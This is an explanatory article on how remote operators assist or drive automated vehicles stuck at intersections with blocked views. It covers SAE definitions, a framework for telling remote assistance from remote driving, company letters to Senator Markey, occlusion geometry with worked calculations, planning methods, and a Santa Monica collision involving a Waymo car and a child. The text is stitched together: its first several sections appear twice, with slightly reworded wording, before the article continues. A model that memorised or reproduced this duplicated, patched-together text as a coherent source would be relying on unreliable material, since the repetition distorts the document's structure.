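# Remote human approval and control of automated vehicles at intersections with blocked views

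## What automated vehicles and remote operators do

A driverless car has stopped at the end of a side street and has to turn onto a busier road. A van parked close to the corner blocks its view to the left, so its sensors cannot detect whether anything is coming. The car can wait for the van to leave. It can creep forward until its sensors reach past the van, but this puts its front end into the lane where another car may be approaching. Or it can send a request over a mobile network to a person in an operations center, who looks at the camera images and sends back an answer, permission to go or, in some systems, steering commands.

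Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks already employ people to respond to vehicles' requests for help, though mostly with problems other than blocked views, such as unusual roadworks, debris or a blocked pick-up zone. A remote operator is anyone who helps or drives the vehicle from elsewhere. An occlusion is a part of the scene that the vehicle's sensors cannot observe because something, such as a van, is in the way. A hidden road user is a car, cyclist or pedestrian that may be in the occlusion, and planning software often assumes there is one as a precaution (a "phantom"). Edging forward means moving a short distance at very low speed to see more.

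### The automated driving system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) drives the car. The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. An ADS is the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions. "Driving" here means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination or the time of departure.

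SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS), because at lower levels a person still does part of the driving. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system handles its own failures but works only under specified conditions, and a Level 5 system works wherever a human driver could drive.

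Those set conditions are the operational design domain (ODD): the places, weather, hours and kinds of road for which the designers built the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Whether a city taxi's domain includes a blocked corner is less obvious. The standard does not treat every temporary change, such as bad weather or obscured lane lines, as an exit from the domain. In one of its examples, a Level 4 vehicle gets stuck at unannounced roadworks inside its domain and needs human help. On that reading, the car stuck behind the van is also inside its domain. Parked vans are common on city streets, and a taxi service that excluded them could hardly operate.

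When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. A Level 4 system must be able to do this by itself, either by stopping in its lane or by leaving traffic and parking. A vehicle waiting at the line for a remote answer is still on its trip, so it is not in a minimal risk condition, but the standard is less clear here. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith took up the problem after Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a power outage in San Francisco. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle arguably belongs at Level 3 if it waits for remote help by simply pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. He wants the standard to set a floor for what counts as a minimal risk condition, and he warns that the term may soon become "mitigated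 risk condition". The International Organization for Standardization's version of the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, is also due for revision.

A car that stops at the line on the side street is out of everyone's way. If it stops a few feet later, after edging into the cross street, it is just as stable and stationary, but it is standing where the hidden road user would arrive. More generally, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that stopping does not by itself reduce risk to an acceptable level, and that a maneuver that ignores the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk".

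### Assistance and driving

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still does all of the driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gear in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS. The standard also covers people who influence a vehicle without driving it. For example, if a police officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, the ADS takes the announcement into account as a driving condition.

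In the standard's simplest example of assistance, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognizes an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The cameras already show the bag, so the assistant only has to recognize it. A van blocking the view at an intersection is a harder case because the operator looks through the same cameras, and none of them can see behind the van.

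The two definitions leave a gap in the middle. "Move forward three feet" could be advice or it could be driving. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose a way to tell. The authors come from Germany's federal highway research institute, from universities and from industry, and they start from the way a typical ADS processes information, in three stages:

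- Sense: the software locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will go.
- Plan: it chooses a behavior, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed along that path.
- Act: a controller follows the plan and passes commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting from driving by the stage at which the vehicle processes the operator's input. If the input enters only at Sense or Plan, the operator is assisting and the automated driving system (ADS) is still the driver. If it enters at Act, the operator is driving. Only the stage matters, not the equipment the operator uses. In their hypothetical example, a vehicle mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the operator responds with a steering wheel and pedals. If the software treats those movements only as a sign that the operator would drive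 straight over the shadow, the operator is assisting.

An automated driving system (ADS) can check a remote assistant's input, replan around it or override it, whereas a remote driver has to avoid collisions personally, perhaps with some help from safety software. In the framework of Shi and colleagues, an ADS inside its operational design domain avoids collisions itself, and the assistant need not keep watching. But an assistant can also send the vehicle somewhere it would not have gone by itself, for instance by telling it that an area is drivable although it has detected an object there. The ADS may then ignore the object. Shi and colleagues count this as operation outside the domain, where the vehicle can no longer avoid collisions reliably and the assistant must watch continuously.

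They do not discuss blocked intersections, and responsibility for avoiding a collision at the corner with the van depends on what the operator's approval does. If it lets the ADS move cautiously while still checking for everything it can detect, the ADS remains responsible for avoiding collisions. If it tells the ADS to stop allowing for a hidden car, the operator has removed the only safeguard holding the vehicle back and should be watching.

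Applying the test requires knowledge of the software, so nobody can do it from the street or from a video of the operator at work. The test also fits best where the three stages are separate modules, and some newer systems train a single model to go from sensor data to driving commands. Brettin and colleagues hold that such a model must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. That is probably right, but it does not help much in determining which stage an operator's click entered.

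### Why "teleoperation" means different things

Some writers use "teleoperation" for everything a remote operator does to help a vehicle. Shi and colleagues use it this way, as a synonym for "remote operation", but they also cite authors who define it strictly as remote driving. Roboticists call the machine a "teleoperator", while road researchers use the word for the person. SAE International avoids "teleoperation" because the literature does not define it consistently.

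Companies tend to use "teleoperation" in the narrow sense of steering a vehicle remotely, usually to say that they don't do it. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven operators of automated vehicles about their remote staff, whom his office calls remote assistance operators. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists give information or advice and cannot drive the trucks. Motional, a robotaxi developer, wrote that it does not use remote assistance operators, but described agents who approve plans the vehicle proposes or suggest other paths, and added that this "is not teleoperation". Zoox, a robotaxi company, calls the people who do similar work "TeleGuidance tacticians". So when a company says it does not teleoperate, it usually means that its staff do not steer. This leaves open how much the staff influence where the vehicle goes. The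 broad sense, which covers both remote assistance and remote driving, is more useful at an intersection with a blocked view, because a single episode there can begin with a question and end with a person steering.

### Four kinds of input at the same corner

Suppose the car sends the operator a question about whether the van is parked or about to pull out, and the operator picks "parked". That answer is a fact about the scene, so it enters at Sense, and the ADS works out the rest. Waymo's staff and vehicles communicate mainly through questions and answers of this kind, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which gives the example of a question about which lane the cones at a construction site are meant to close.

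The car can also propose a short move for the operator to approve. The approval selects a behavior, which belongs to Plan, and the ADS carries out the move while it keeps watching. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says its agents suggest or approve driving choices, though not specifically at blocked intersections. The abstract of Waymo's patent application *Methods and Systems for Gradually Adjusting Vehicle Sensor Perspective Using Remote Assistance* (European Patent Office, 2022) describes this exchange for a vehicle with a partly blocked view, but the application is not evidence that anyone uses the method.

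The operator could also draw a path, such as one that goes wide around the van. The path still enters at Plan, and the vehicle can reject it. Waymo reserves path proposals for its most complex cases. In its letter to Markey, it describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into that route.

Steering is the only one of the four that clearly belongs to Act. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may steer vehicles remotely. They may take direct control as a last resort, once the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and may drive it no faster than 10 mph. This lets them move a badly positioned vehicle without waiting for a field crew.

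Some commands fall between approving and steering. Tesla lists a "nudge", a short, low-speed move forward or backward, separately from direct control. Waymo has a tool with which a specially trained agent can prompt a stopped vehicle to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, out of a lane on a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Both resemble edging forward at an intersection, although neither company presents them as a way to see past an obstruction. Under Shi and colleagues' test, each would count as assistance if the command goes to a planner that can refuse it, and as remote driving if it goes straight to the controller. The letters do not include enough detail to tell which applies. I think a regulator should ask this first about any command that makes a car move slowly.

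## What automated vehicles and remote operators do

A driverless car stops at the end of a side street and has to turn onto a busier road. A van parked close to the corner blocks its view to the left, so its sensors cannot detect traffic coming from that side. The car can wait for the van to leave. It can creep forward until its sensors reach past the van, which puts its front end into a lane where another car may be approaching. Or it can send a request over a mobile network to a person in an operations center, who looks at the camera images and answers a question, gives permission to proceed or, in some systems, sends steering commands.

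Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks already employ people to respond to such requests, though often for other problems, such as unusual roadworks or a blocked pick-up zone. Engineers call the area behind the van an occlusion, meaning a part of the scene that something blocks from the vehicle's sensors. A hidden road user is a car, cyclist or pedestrian that may be in that area. As a precaution, planning software often assumes there is one, called a "phantom". Edging forward is a short move at very low speed to see more. A remote operator is anyone who helps or drives the vehicle from elsewhere.

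### The automated driving system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) drives the car. The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions. "Driving" here means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination or departure time.

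SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as an automated driving system (ADS), because at lower levels a person still does part of the driving. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system handles its own failures but works only under set conditions, while a Level 5 system works in any conditions a human driver could manage.

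Those set conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), and they cover the places, weather, hours and kinds of road for which the designers built the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. It is not obvious whether a blocked corner lies inside a city taxi's domain. Under J3016, a temporary change such as bad weather or obscured lane lines does not necessarily take a vehicle out of its domain. In one of the examples, a Level 4 vehicle gets stuck at unannounced roadworks inside its domain and needs human help. On that reading, the car stuck behind the van is also inside its domain. Parked vans are so common on city streets that a taxi service could hardly operate if its domain excluded them.

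When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. A Level 4 system must be able to do this by itself, either by stopping in its lane or by leaving traffic and parking. A vehicle waiting at the line for an answer is still on its trip, and the definitions are less clear about this case. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith addressed the problem in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after Waymo's driverless taxis appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes during a power outage in San Francisco. He writes that a vehicle arguably belongs at Level 3 if it waits for remote help by simply pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, and he warns that the term may soon become "mitigated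 risk condition". The International Organization for Standardization's version of the text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, is also due for revision.

At the side street, a difference of a few feet in where a car stops changes the risk. A car that stops at the line is out of everyone's way, while one that stops after edging into the cross street is just as stable but is standing where the hidden road user would arrive. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) argues that stopping does not by itself reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that a maneuver that ignores the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk".

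### Assistance and driving

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person responds to an event by giving a driverless vehicle information or advice, so that it can continue its trip when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still does all of the driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gear in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS. People can also influence a vehicle without driving it. For example, SAE International treats a police officer's loudspeaker announcement that a stop sign no longer applies as only a condition that the ADS takes into account.

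In the standard's simplest example of assistance, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognizes an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The cameras already show the bag, so the assistant only has to recognize it. A van that blocks the view is a harder case because none of the vehicle's cameras can see behind it, and the assistant looks through the same cameras.

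The two definitions leave a gap in the middle. "Move forward three feet" could be advice or it could be driving. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose a way to tell. The authors come from Germany's federal highway research institute, from universities and from industry, and they start from the way a typical ADS processes information, in three stages:

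- Sense: the software locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will go.
- Plan: it chooses a behavior, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed along that path.
- Act: a controller follows the plan and passes commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

Shi and colleagues classify the operator's role by the stage at which the vehicle processes the operator's input. If the input enters only at Sense or Plan, the operator is assisting and the ADS is still the driver. If it enters at Act, the operator is driving. No other factor, including the operator's equipment, affects the classification. In their example, a vehicle mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the operator responds with a steering wheel and pedals. If the software treats those movements only as a sign that the operator would drive straight over the shadow,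 the operator is assisting.

An ADS can check a remote assistant's input, replan around it or override it, whereas a remote driver has to avoid collisions personally, perhaps with some help from safety software. In the framework of Shi and colleagues, an ADS inside its domain avoids collisions itself and the assistant need not keep watching. But an assistant can also send the vehicle somewhere it would not have gone on its own information, for instance by telling it that an area is drivable although it has detected an object there. The ADS may then ignore the object. Shi and colleagues count this as operation outside the domain, where the vehicle can no longer avoid collisions reliably and the assistant must watch continuously.

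They do not discuss blocked intersections, and the corner with the van could be classified either way, depending on what the operator's approval does. If the approval releases a cautious move that the ADS still checks against everything it can see, the ADS keeps its responsibility for collisions. If the approval tells the ADS to stop allowing for a hidden car, the operator has removed the safeguard that was holding the vehicle back and should be watching.

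A practical weakness of the test is that it requires knowledge of the software, so nobody can apply it from the street or from a video of the operator at work. It also fits best where the three stages are separate modules, and some developers instead train a single model to go from sensor data to driving. Brettin and colleagues hold that such a model must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. That is probably right, but it does not help much in determining which stage an operator's click entered.

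### Why "teleoperation" means different things

Some writers use "teleoperation" for everything a remote operator does to help a vehicle. Shi and colleagues, for example, treat it as a synonym for "remote operation", but they also cite authors who say that, strictly, it means only remote driving. In robotics a "teleoperator" is the machine, while road researchers use the word for the person. SAE International avoids "teleoperation" because the literature does not define it consistently.

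Companies tend to use "teleoperation" in the narrow sense of remote driving, usually to deny that they do it. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven operators of automated vehicles about their remote staff, whom his office calls remote assistance operators. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists give information or advice and cannot drive the trucks. Motional, a robotaxi developer, wrote that it does not use remote assistance operators. It then described agents who approve plans the vehicle proposes or suggest other paths, and added that this "is not teleoperation". Zoox, another robotaxi company, calls the people who do similar work "TeleGuidance tacticians". So when a company denies that it teleoperates, it usually means that nobody there steers, which leaves open how much the staff influence where the vehicle goes. The broad sense,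 which covers both remote assistance and remote driving, is more useful at a blocked corner, where a single episode can begin with a question and end with a person steering.

### Four kinds of input at the same corner

The car might send the operator a question about whether a van is parked or about to pull out. If the operator picks "parked", that answer enters at Sense as a fact about the scene, and the ADS works out the rest. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes staff and vehicles communicating mainly through questions and answers. Its example is a construction site, where the question is which lane the cones close.

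The car can also propose a short move for the operator to approve. The approval selects a behavior, which is part of Plan, and the ADS carries out the move while continuing to monitor its surroundings. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, says its agents suggest or approve driving choices, though it doesn't refer specifically to intersections with blocked views. Waymo has applied for a patent on this exchange for a vehicle with a partly blocked view, according to the abstract of *Methods and Systems for Gradually Adjusting Vehicle Sensor Perspective Using Remote Assistance* (European Patent Office, 2022), but a patent application does not show that anyone uses the method.

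The operator could also draw a path, such as one that swings wide of the van. The path still enters at Plan, and the vehicle can reject it. Waymo keeps path proposals for its most complex cases. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

Of the four, only steering plainly belongs to Act. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to tell Markey that its staff may steer. As a last resort, they may take direct control when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that a vehicle in a bad position does not have to wait for a field crew.

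Some commands fall between approving and steering, and an outsider cannot classify them. Tesla lists a "nudge", a short, low-speed move forward or backward, separately from direct control. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped vehicle to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, out of a lane on a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Both commands resemble edging forward at an intersection, although neither company presents them as a way to see past an obstruction. Under the test of Shi and colleagues, each would be assistance if the command goes to a planner that can refuse it, and remote driving if it goes straight to the controller. Neither company says which applies, and a regulator would want to know that first.

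### From blocked view to driving on

Distance delays every one of these inputs. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median at about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. The operator takes longer than that to read and reply, so the whole exchange lasts several seconds. Waymo's assistants don't follow particular cars and respond only when a vehicle sends a request. In February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43.

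Brettin and colleagues describe how a remote operator usually helps a vehicle through a construction site. The ADS drives up to the site and calls the operator, the vehicle passes through with the operator's help, and then the connection closes and the ADS continues alone. They worry most about the passage through the site, because if the link fails there, neither the ADS nor the operator may be able to bring the vehicle to a proper stop.

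When a blocked view stops a car at an intersection, the automated driving system (ADS) must decide whether to wait, edge forward on its own or request help from a remote operator. If it requests help, it sends the operator camera images and other sensor data. The operator must use these to gain situational awareness, which means perceiving what is in the scene, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. The operator then answers the request or takes control. Once the car has passed the obstruction, the ADS drives on without help.

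## Why a blocked view stops a vehicle at an intersection

Before the car on the side street can pull out, its ADS has to establish that no approaching vehicle can reach the crossing point first. This depends on how far its sensors reach along the busier road past the parked van, and on how far another car travels while the automated car gets clear. Both distances can be calculated from simple geometry and a few assumptions. When the van is badly parked, the sensors' reach can be less than a fifth of the distance the other car travels.

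### How far the car sees and how far it needs to see

Suppose the car stands at a right angle to the crossing lane, with a sensor d meters from the lane's centerline. The corner of the van that limits the view is w meters to the side of the sensor and p meters from the same centerline. The longest useful line of sight runs from the sensor, just past that corner, to the centerline. Measured from the sensor, the corner is d − p meters ahead and w meters to the side, while the point where the line meets the centerline is d meters ahead and L meters to the side. The two triangles have the same shape, so L/d equals w/(d − p), and

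L = w·d / (d − p)

The car can see only L meters of the crossing lane. Starting from rest with constant acceleration a, it takes √(2s/a) seconds to travel s meters. Cross traffic at speed v covers v·√(2s/a) meters in that time, so L must be at least that long for the other driver to avoid braking.

In one example, a van blocks an automated car's view of cross traffic. The van's corner is 4 m to the side and 3 m from the centerline. To get clear, the car has to travel 10 m, which covers the lane, its own length and about 2 m to spare. At a gentle acceleration of 2 m/s², this takes 3.2 seconds, during which a car approaching at 50 km/h (31 mph) travels about 44 m. With its sensor 6 m from the centerline, the automated car can see only 8 m along the cross street.

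Creeping forward improves the view slowly at first and then very quickly, because d − p shrinks toward zero. The values in the table are for a lane 3.5 m wide and a roof sensor 2 m behind the front bumper.

| Sensor to centerline | Visible stretch of lane | Front bumper |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m | 8 m | 2.25 m short of the lane |
| 4.0 m | 16 m | 0.25 m short of the lane |
| 3.75 m | 20 m | at the lane's edge |
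| 3.5 m | 28 m | 0.25 m inside the lane |
| 3.3 m | 44 m | 0.45 m inside the lane |

At the edge of the lane, the car has less than half the view it needs. By the time it can see enough, its nose is 0.45 m into the path of the traffic it is checking for.

Changing the traffic assumptions barely moves that point. If cross traffic travels at 30 km/h, the car needs to see only 26 m, but its nose still ends up about 0.2 m inside the lane. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which sets out the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) framework, gives a looser rule that lets a car without priority pull out as long as the other car can still stop in time. If the other driver reacts within a second and brakes at 5 m/s², that takes 33 m, and the nose is a third of a meter inside the lane. The position of the van matters much more. If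 it stood one meter farther back from the road, the car would see the 44 m it needs with its nose still 0.65 m short of the lane. With these dimensions, the van's corner must be at least about 3.4 m from the centerline for the car to see that far without entering the lane.

The formula covers driving straight across. Turning into the lane takes more room because the car has to reach the speed of the traffic behind it. At 2 m/s², it takes seven seconds to reach 50 km/h. In that time, a following car travelling at 50 km/h closes the distance by 48 m, not counting the turning car's length or a following gap.

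### Where the sensor sits

Mounting the same sensor on the front bumper instead of the roof solves the problem in this example. The sensor still has to be 3.3 m from the centerline, but now the nose is there too, so the car stops 1.55 m short of the lane with a full view. For each centimeter the sensor sits behind the bumper, the car must advance another centimeter without that view. A bumper sensor is lower, though, so its view can be blocked by a low parked car that a roof sensor may see over. Neither can see over a van.

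Human drivers also sit well behind the bumper. Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018), in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, write that when a tall tree or building stands beside a left turn, drivers lean forward, pull the car slightly ahead and wait until they can confirm a gap. Leaning forward changes the driver's viewpoint, as moving a sensor does for an automated vehicle.

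### Phantoms and reachable sets

Many planners place a phantom, an assumed road user, in the hidden area because planning software needs a definite object to avoid. *Method of handling occlusions at intersections in operation of autonomous vehicle* (Petroff, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2022), a patent assigned to the self-driving developer Argo AI, describes one way to do this. The software divides the intersection into small cells and marks each as visible or hidden. It then moves along the crossing lane, away from the intersection, and tests at each sampled point whether a shape the size of a road user fits entirely into hidden cells. If it fits, the software places a phantom there and assumes that it is driving toward the intersection, for example at the speed limit. If part of the shape falls in a visible cell, the software adds no phantom, since the sensors would have detected part of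 a real vehicle. A gap too small for a car can still hide a cyclist, so software that tests only for cars would miss the cyclist.

The software then compares arrival times. If the phantom would reach the area where the two lanes overlap before the vehicle has left it, the vehicle slows, keeps checking and, if nothing changes, stops. Petroff and colleagues also give a formula for how much of the crossing lane a moving vehicle has to check. It multiplies the vehicle's distance to the overlap by the speed of cross traffic and divides the result by the vehicle's own speed. A vehicle 10 m away at 5 m/s has to check 28 m of a 50 km/h road. At 1 m/s it has to check 139 m, and at a standstill the formula divides by zero. They allow for other equations, and a stopped vehicle needs one that includes acceleration, like the one above. Still, a vehicle that slows down out of caution takes longer to cross,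 so it needs to see farther.

One phantom represents one guess about where the hidden car is and how fast it is moving. A reachable set covers every such guess by including all the places a hidden road user could be after t seconds, given some limits on how it moves. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) assume a hidden vehicle wherever an edge of the automated vehicle's field of view cuts across a relevant lane. The hidden vehicle may be anywhere along that edge, point up to 22.5 degrees to either side and travel at any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit. They compute the area it could reach with acceleration of up to 10 m/s² in any direction, then the area it could reach by following its lane, and keep the overlap.

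On a straight road, if the view ends L meters away, after t seconds the set covers everything from that point to v·t meters closer. The condition that L must be at least v·√(2s/a) is the same test in one dimension, because it requires that the front of the set not reach the crossing before the car has left it.

Ten times a second, Orzechowski and colleagues' planner looks for a short move and a following fail-safe maneuver that both avoid all the reachable sets. If it finds no such pair, it carries out the fail-safe maneuver it verified in the previous step. They simulated this at a T-junction modeled on a real one, where a container, doubled in size for effect, hid the main road until the vehicle was about 2 m from the lane it was joining. A planner that considered only visible traffic kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, then detected the other car and braked too late to be sure of avoiding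 it. With reachable sets, the vehicle slowed early and stopped to give way. On an empty road, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s. The simulation assumed perfect detection of everything in view, which real sensors do not achieve.

Such sets are larger than necessary if the software does not use its recent observations. In another of the simulated scenarios, a passing car blocked the view of a lane that had been partly visible a moment earlier, and the vehicle slowed more than necessary because the method treated the newly hidden area as if it could contain anything. Newer planners take earlier observations into account. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) considers only hidden vehicles that could have reached their present positions by a route consistent with earlier views, the road map and the limits of their motion.

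In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) present a planner that chooses the best plan for the case that nobody appears, but takes a step only if it would still have a safe fallback whatever appeared. They tested it in a simulated approach to the crest of a hill, not at an intersection. A planner with only a last-moment safety check braked hard after two seconds, whether or not there was a car behind the crest. Theirs slowed down earlier and never needed emergency braking.

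A different family of planners estimates the probability that a road user is hidden from view. The planner by Yu and colleagues places thousands of points along the unseen stretches of lane, each with a random position and speed, moves them forward 1.5 seconds and counts how many land near the car's intended path. It then picks the acceleration that minimizes a combined measure of risk and delay. In simulated left turns at intersections, some with layouts from real maps of Ann Arbor, Michigan, this cut the collision rate by a factor of 4.8 compared with a planner that ignored hidden traffic. Other methods learn the probabilities from traffic data, but according to *Don't double it* (2026), they tend to produce so many candidate hidden road users that the planner has trouble processing them all. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) notes that reachable sets allow provably safe plans but are hard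 to tune without disrupting traffic, while probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety.

### How strict caution stops the car for good

In the van example, the sensor is 6 m from the centerline and 8 m of the lane is in view. A hidden car could reach the crossing in 0.6 seconds, and the automated car needs 3.2 seconds to cross. No move passes the test, so the automated car stays where it is. The software repeats the calculation a tenth of a second later, but the result is the same because the van is still blocking the view.

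The vehicle cannot rule out a hidden car by waiting or by remembering what it saw earlier. The far end of the hidden stretch of road is also out of view, so another car could enter there at any moment. The assumed speeds for hidden cars include zero, so a car could have been standing behind the van all along.

A strict rule also forbids edging forward for a better view. The car can see the 44 m it needs only once its nose is inside the lane. At the lane's edge it sees 20 m, which an approaching car covers in 1.4 seconds. Orzechowski and colleagues point out that a full stop counts as a safe state only while the vehicle is not merging into or crossing another lane. A car with its nose over the edge therefore has no fail-safe maneuver left, unless the software assumes that the other driver will brake or steer around it, which is no longer the worst case. The planner of Nyberg and colleagues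 has the same problem, at least in the form they tested, because its fallback is to brake to a stop. That works in front of a crest because the vehicle stops in its own lane.

This deadlock depends on the geometry. In all three intersections that Orzechowski and colleagues simulated, the vehicle could see enough in time to get through. In this example, the car could proceed if the van were parked farther back, which the software cannot control, or if the car had a sensor in its bumper.

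The sets are also less strict than they look. A cap at 110% of the speed limit leaves out a driver doing 80 km/h on a 50 km/h road, who would cover 70 m during the crossing. Without a cap, no view would be long enough. Every planner that moves at all therefore already assumes something about other people's behavior. A planner gets out of the deadlock by assuming a little more, either that hidden drivers will brake for a vehicle's front end in their lane or that the hidden stretch is probably empty.

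The risk in the second assumption depends on how busy the road is. If cars arrive at random at 300 an hour, a car that pulls out from the line with 8 m of view will meet another car in the hidden 36 m about one time in five. At 30 cars an hour, it will do so about one time in fifty. Most of those drivers would brake, but a fleet meets corners like this many times a day, and even one in fifty would be far too high for a routine maneuver. Edging forward is much less dangerous than pulling out blind, since the car exposes only its nose and can stop as soon as it detects something, but it still relies on the other driver to leave half a meter.

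In the patent of Petroff and colleagues, a vehicle that has stopped this way waits for a "proceed override command", which may come from a human operator, from another obstacle check, or automatically after a set time. The timer is the weakest of these, because elapsed time gives no information about what is behind the van. If the vehicle drives on when the timer runs out, it takes the risk it had stopped to avoid. Whether a human operator does better depends on what that person can learn from the same blocked cameras.

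### Hidden pedestrians and the Santa Monica collision

Automated vehicles do not always stop when their view is blocked, and sometimes they are not careful enough. Nyberg and colleagues list three intersection collisions in which something blocked a Waymo vehicle's view of the other party. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car in October 2023 and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, a stopped SUV hid a left-turning car in April 2024. The injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame. Apple, which was then testing vehicles with safety drivers, reported that drivers had to take over 11 times in 2023 because something blocked the sensors' view.

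Pedestrians are slow, but they make the problem harder because they can be hidden in much smaller spaces and much closer to the car. A child running at 10 km/h covers about 9 m during the 3.2-second crossing, so the car at the corner has to account for the area directly behind the van as well as the road beyond it.

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem et al., 2023) calculates the highest speed at which a car driving past parked vehicles, rather than through an intersection, could still stop if a pedestrian stepped out. The result depends on assumptions about braking, reaction time and the pedestrian's speed, but even without worst-case assumptions the car had to slow down dramatically.

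A simplified calculation shows how much those assumptions, including the child's speed set in the software, affect which children the car can avoid. To be sure of avoiding a frontal collision, the car must have stopped by the time the child reaches its path. Suppose the child starts 1.5 m from that path, the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and it brakes at 8 m/s². If the child walks at 5 km/h, the car can drive at up to about 22 km/h (14 mph). If the child runs at 10 km/h, the limit drops to 7 km/h. If the running child starts 0.8 m from the path, no speed is low enough, because the child gets there before the car begins to brake.

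Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not make this choice alone, and rules gave them little guidance in 2023. An EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, requires "risk minimising behaviour" around obstructed pedestrians without defining it. It also requires the vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who crosses from an occlusion, which they consider physically impossible in some scenarios. They find the RSS framework no clearer. Its documentation calls slowing for a person who might emerge from any occlusion "too defensive", but its criteria for escaping responsibility could require driving slower than 10 km/h.

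A collision in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, raised this question of speed. This account follows the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school was driving north at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, and a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight, causing minor injuries.

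Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the ADS detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison favors the car's reactions, but because it begins when the child appears, it does not show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

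In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, focuses its investigation on whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the hour, the school and the children nearby. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters a little because a driver might expect doors to open in a queue at a school gate. In November 2026, a Reuters report on a separate investigation, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentioned the Santa Monica case but gave no outcome.

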